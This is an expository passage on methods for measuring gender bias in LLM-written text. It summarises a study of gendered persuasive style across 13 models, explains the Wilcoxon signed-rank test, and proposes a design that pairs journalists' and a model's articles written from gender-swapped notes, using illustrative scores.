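The summary tests measure who appears, not how the model describes them. In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026) measured style. They asked 13 models for persuasive messages, such as a request to swap lunch shifts with "my female coworker" or "my male coworker", and for political arguments aimed at a female or male audience. Each set had 150 prompts. The researchers left three models out of the argument test because they refused too often.

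GPT-4o compared the two texts in each pair on 19 qualities, including warmth, directness and appeals to emotion, using a scale from -3 to 3. It judged every pair twice, once in each order, and Pauli and colleagues averaged the results to remove any preference for the text that came first.

They then used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to see whether the differences consistently leaned one way. The test ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, then adds up the ranks of the positive and negative differences separately. Suppose five pairs differ by +3, +2, +1.5, +1 and -0.5. Their ranks are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, so the positive ranks total 14 and the negative ranks total 1. With only five pairs, chance would produce a split at least this uneven one time in eight. With 150 pairs, chance would almost never produce an equally lopsided split. The test suits sentiment data because one extreme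 score, such as -0.7 for "abhorrent", can't dominate the result.

All 13 models showed significant differences. Text for women was generally warmer, more polite, more emotional and more focused on relationships. Text for men was more direct and relied more on logic and practical goals. In one pair, Llama 3.3 promoted language lessons to a brother as a "game-changer" for careers and travel, and to a sister as a chance to spend "quality time together". Newer models were not necessarily better; in the messages, GPT-5 had a significantly larger gender gap than GPT-4.1.

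Pauli and colleagues checked the judge thoroughly. Human annotators who read Llama 3.3's texts also found those written for women warmer and those written for men more assertive. A second judge model ranked the 19 qualities similarly, with correlations of 0.85 for messages and 0.81 for arguments. When the researchers replaced gendered words in the texts with neutral ones, the judge's results hardly changed, so it was not just reacting to words such as "bro".

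These are messages to women and men, not articles about them, and a model may adapt its tone to a reader without describing women differently in a news report. But the result shows that current models can write differently to women without being negative. A sentiment tool would probably give the warmer texts higher scores.

### What each comparison isolates

Swapping a person's gender in a text tests whether gender changes what the model writes, but not whether a journalist would have made the same change. Pairing the model's articles with human-written ones measures how far the model departs from existing journalism. Because the women and men in real stories did different things, pairing can't show that gender caused the departure. The difference in differences has the same problem, since it may compare a female judge with a male defendant.

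The two methods can therefore disagree without either being wrong. A model that copies a newspaper's habit of mentioning women's clothes would pass the newspaper comparison but fail the swap. The reverse would happen with a model that describes everyone more cheerfully than reporters do.

Swapping also has practical limits. Some stories, such as those about a pregnancy discrimination case or the final of a women's tournament, depend on gender, and a swap would make them false or absurd. Excluding them removes much of the coverage that centers on women. Results can also depend on a prompt's exact wording. *Bias Beyond English* (2023), a study of gender and other biases in sentiment tools, cites evidence that sentence templates are brittle and recommends testing several paraphrases of each.

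### A design that crosses the two

A researcher could combine the methods by having both journalists and a model write from gender-swapped notes. Suppose the notes describe a chief executive who resigns after a company loses $40 million. The executive is Anna Keller in half of the copies and Andrew Keller in the other half. The researcher gives each journalist one version at random, since anyone who saw both would guess the purpose, and has the model write several articles from each version. The table shows invented average sentiment scores for the sentences about Keller.

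| Writer | Anna Keller | Andrew Keller | Anna minus Andrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 0.02 | 0.06 | −0.04 |
| Model | 0.05 | 0.15 | −0.10 |
| Model minus journalists | +0.03 | +0.09 | −0.06 |

If the real executive were a woman, an ordinary newspaper comparison would use only the first column. The model scores 0.03 higher than the journalists in that column, so it appears to treat her slightly better. A swap test of the model alone would use only the second row, where the model favors Andrew by 0.10. With all four cells, the researcher can see that journalists also favor Andrew, by 0.04, and that the model widens the gap by 0.06.

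This last figure is also a difference in differences, but the executive and their record are the same in both columns. The researcher could replace the sentiment score with a measure of agency or reader ratings.

A third set of notes could omit the executive's gender. The researcher could then count how often the model makes the executive a man, a woman or neither, and compare the results with the actual share of women among chief executives. This would measure the gender the model assigns separately from its tone.

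Paying the journalists is the main cost. If each article's average score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.12, the final figure for a single story, which combines four articles, has a standard deviation of about 0.24. Detecting a gap of 0.06 with 80 percent probability would then take about 125 stories, or 250 commissioned articles at two per story. If the model wrote five articles per version, this would fall to about 75 stories and 150 commissioned articles.

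A cheaper version would use published articles for the human side and swap the subject's gender only in the notes given to the model. It would measure the model's gender gap and how much its articles differ from the published ones on the same stories. But each published article exists in only one version, with either a woman or a man as its subject, so the researcher couldn't tell how much of the model's gap journalists share.
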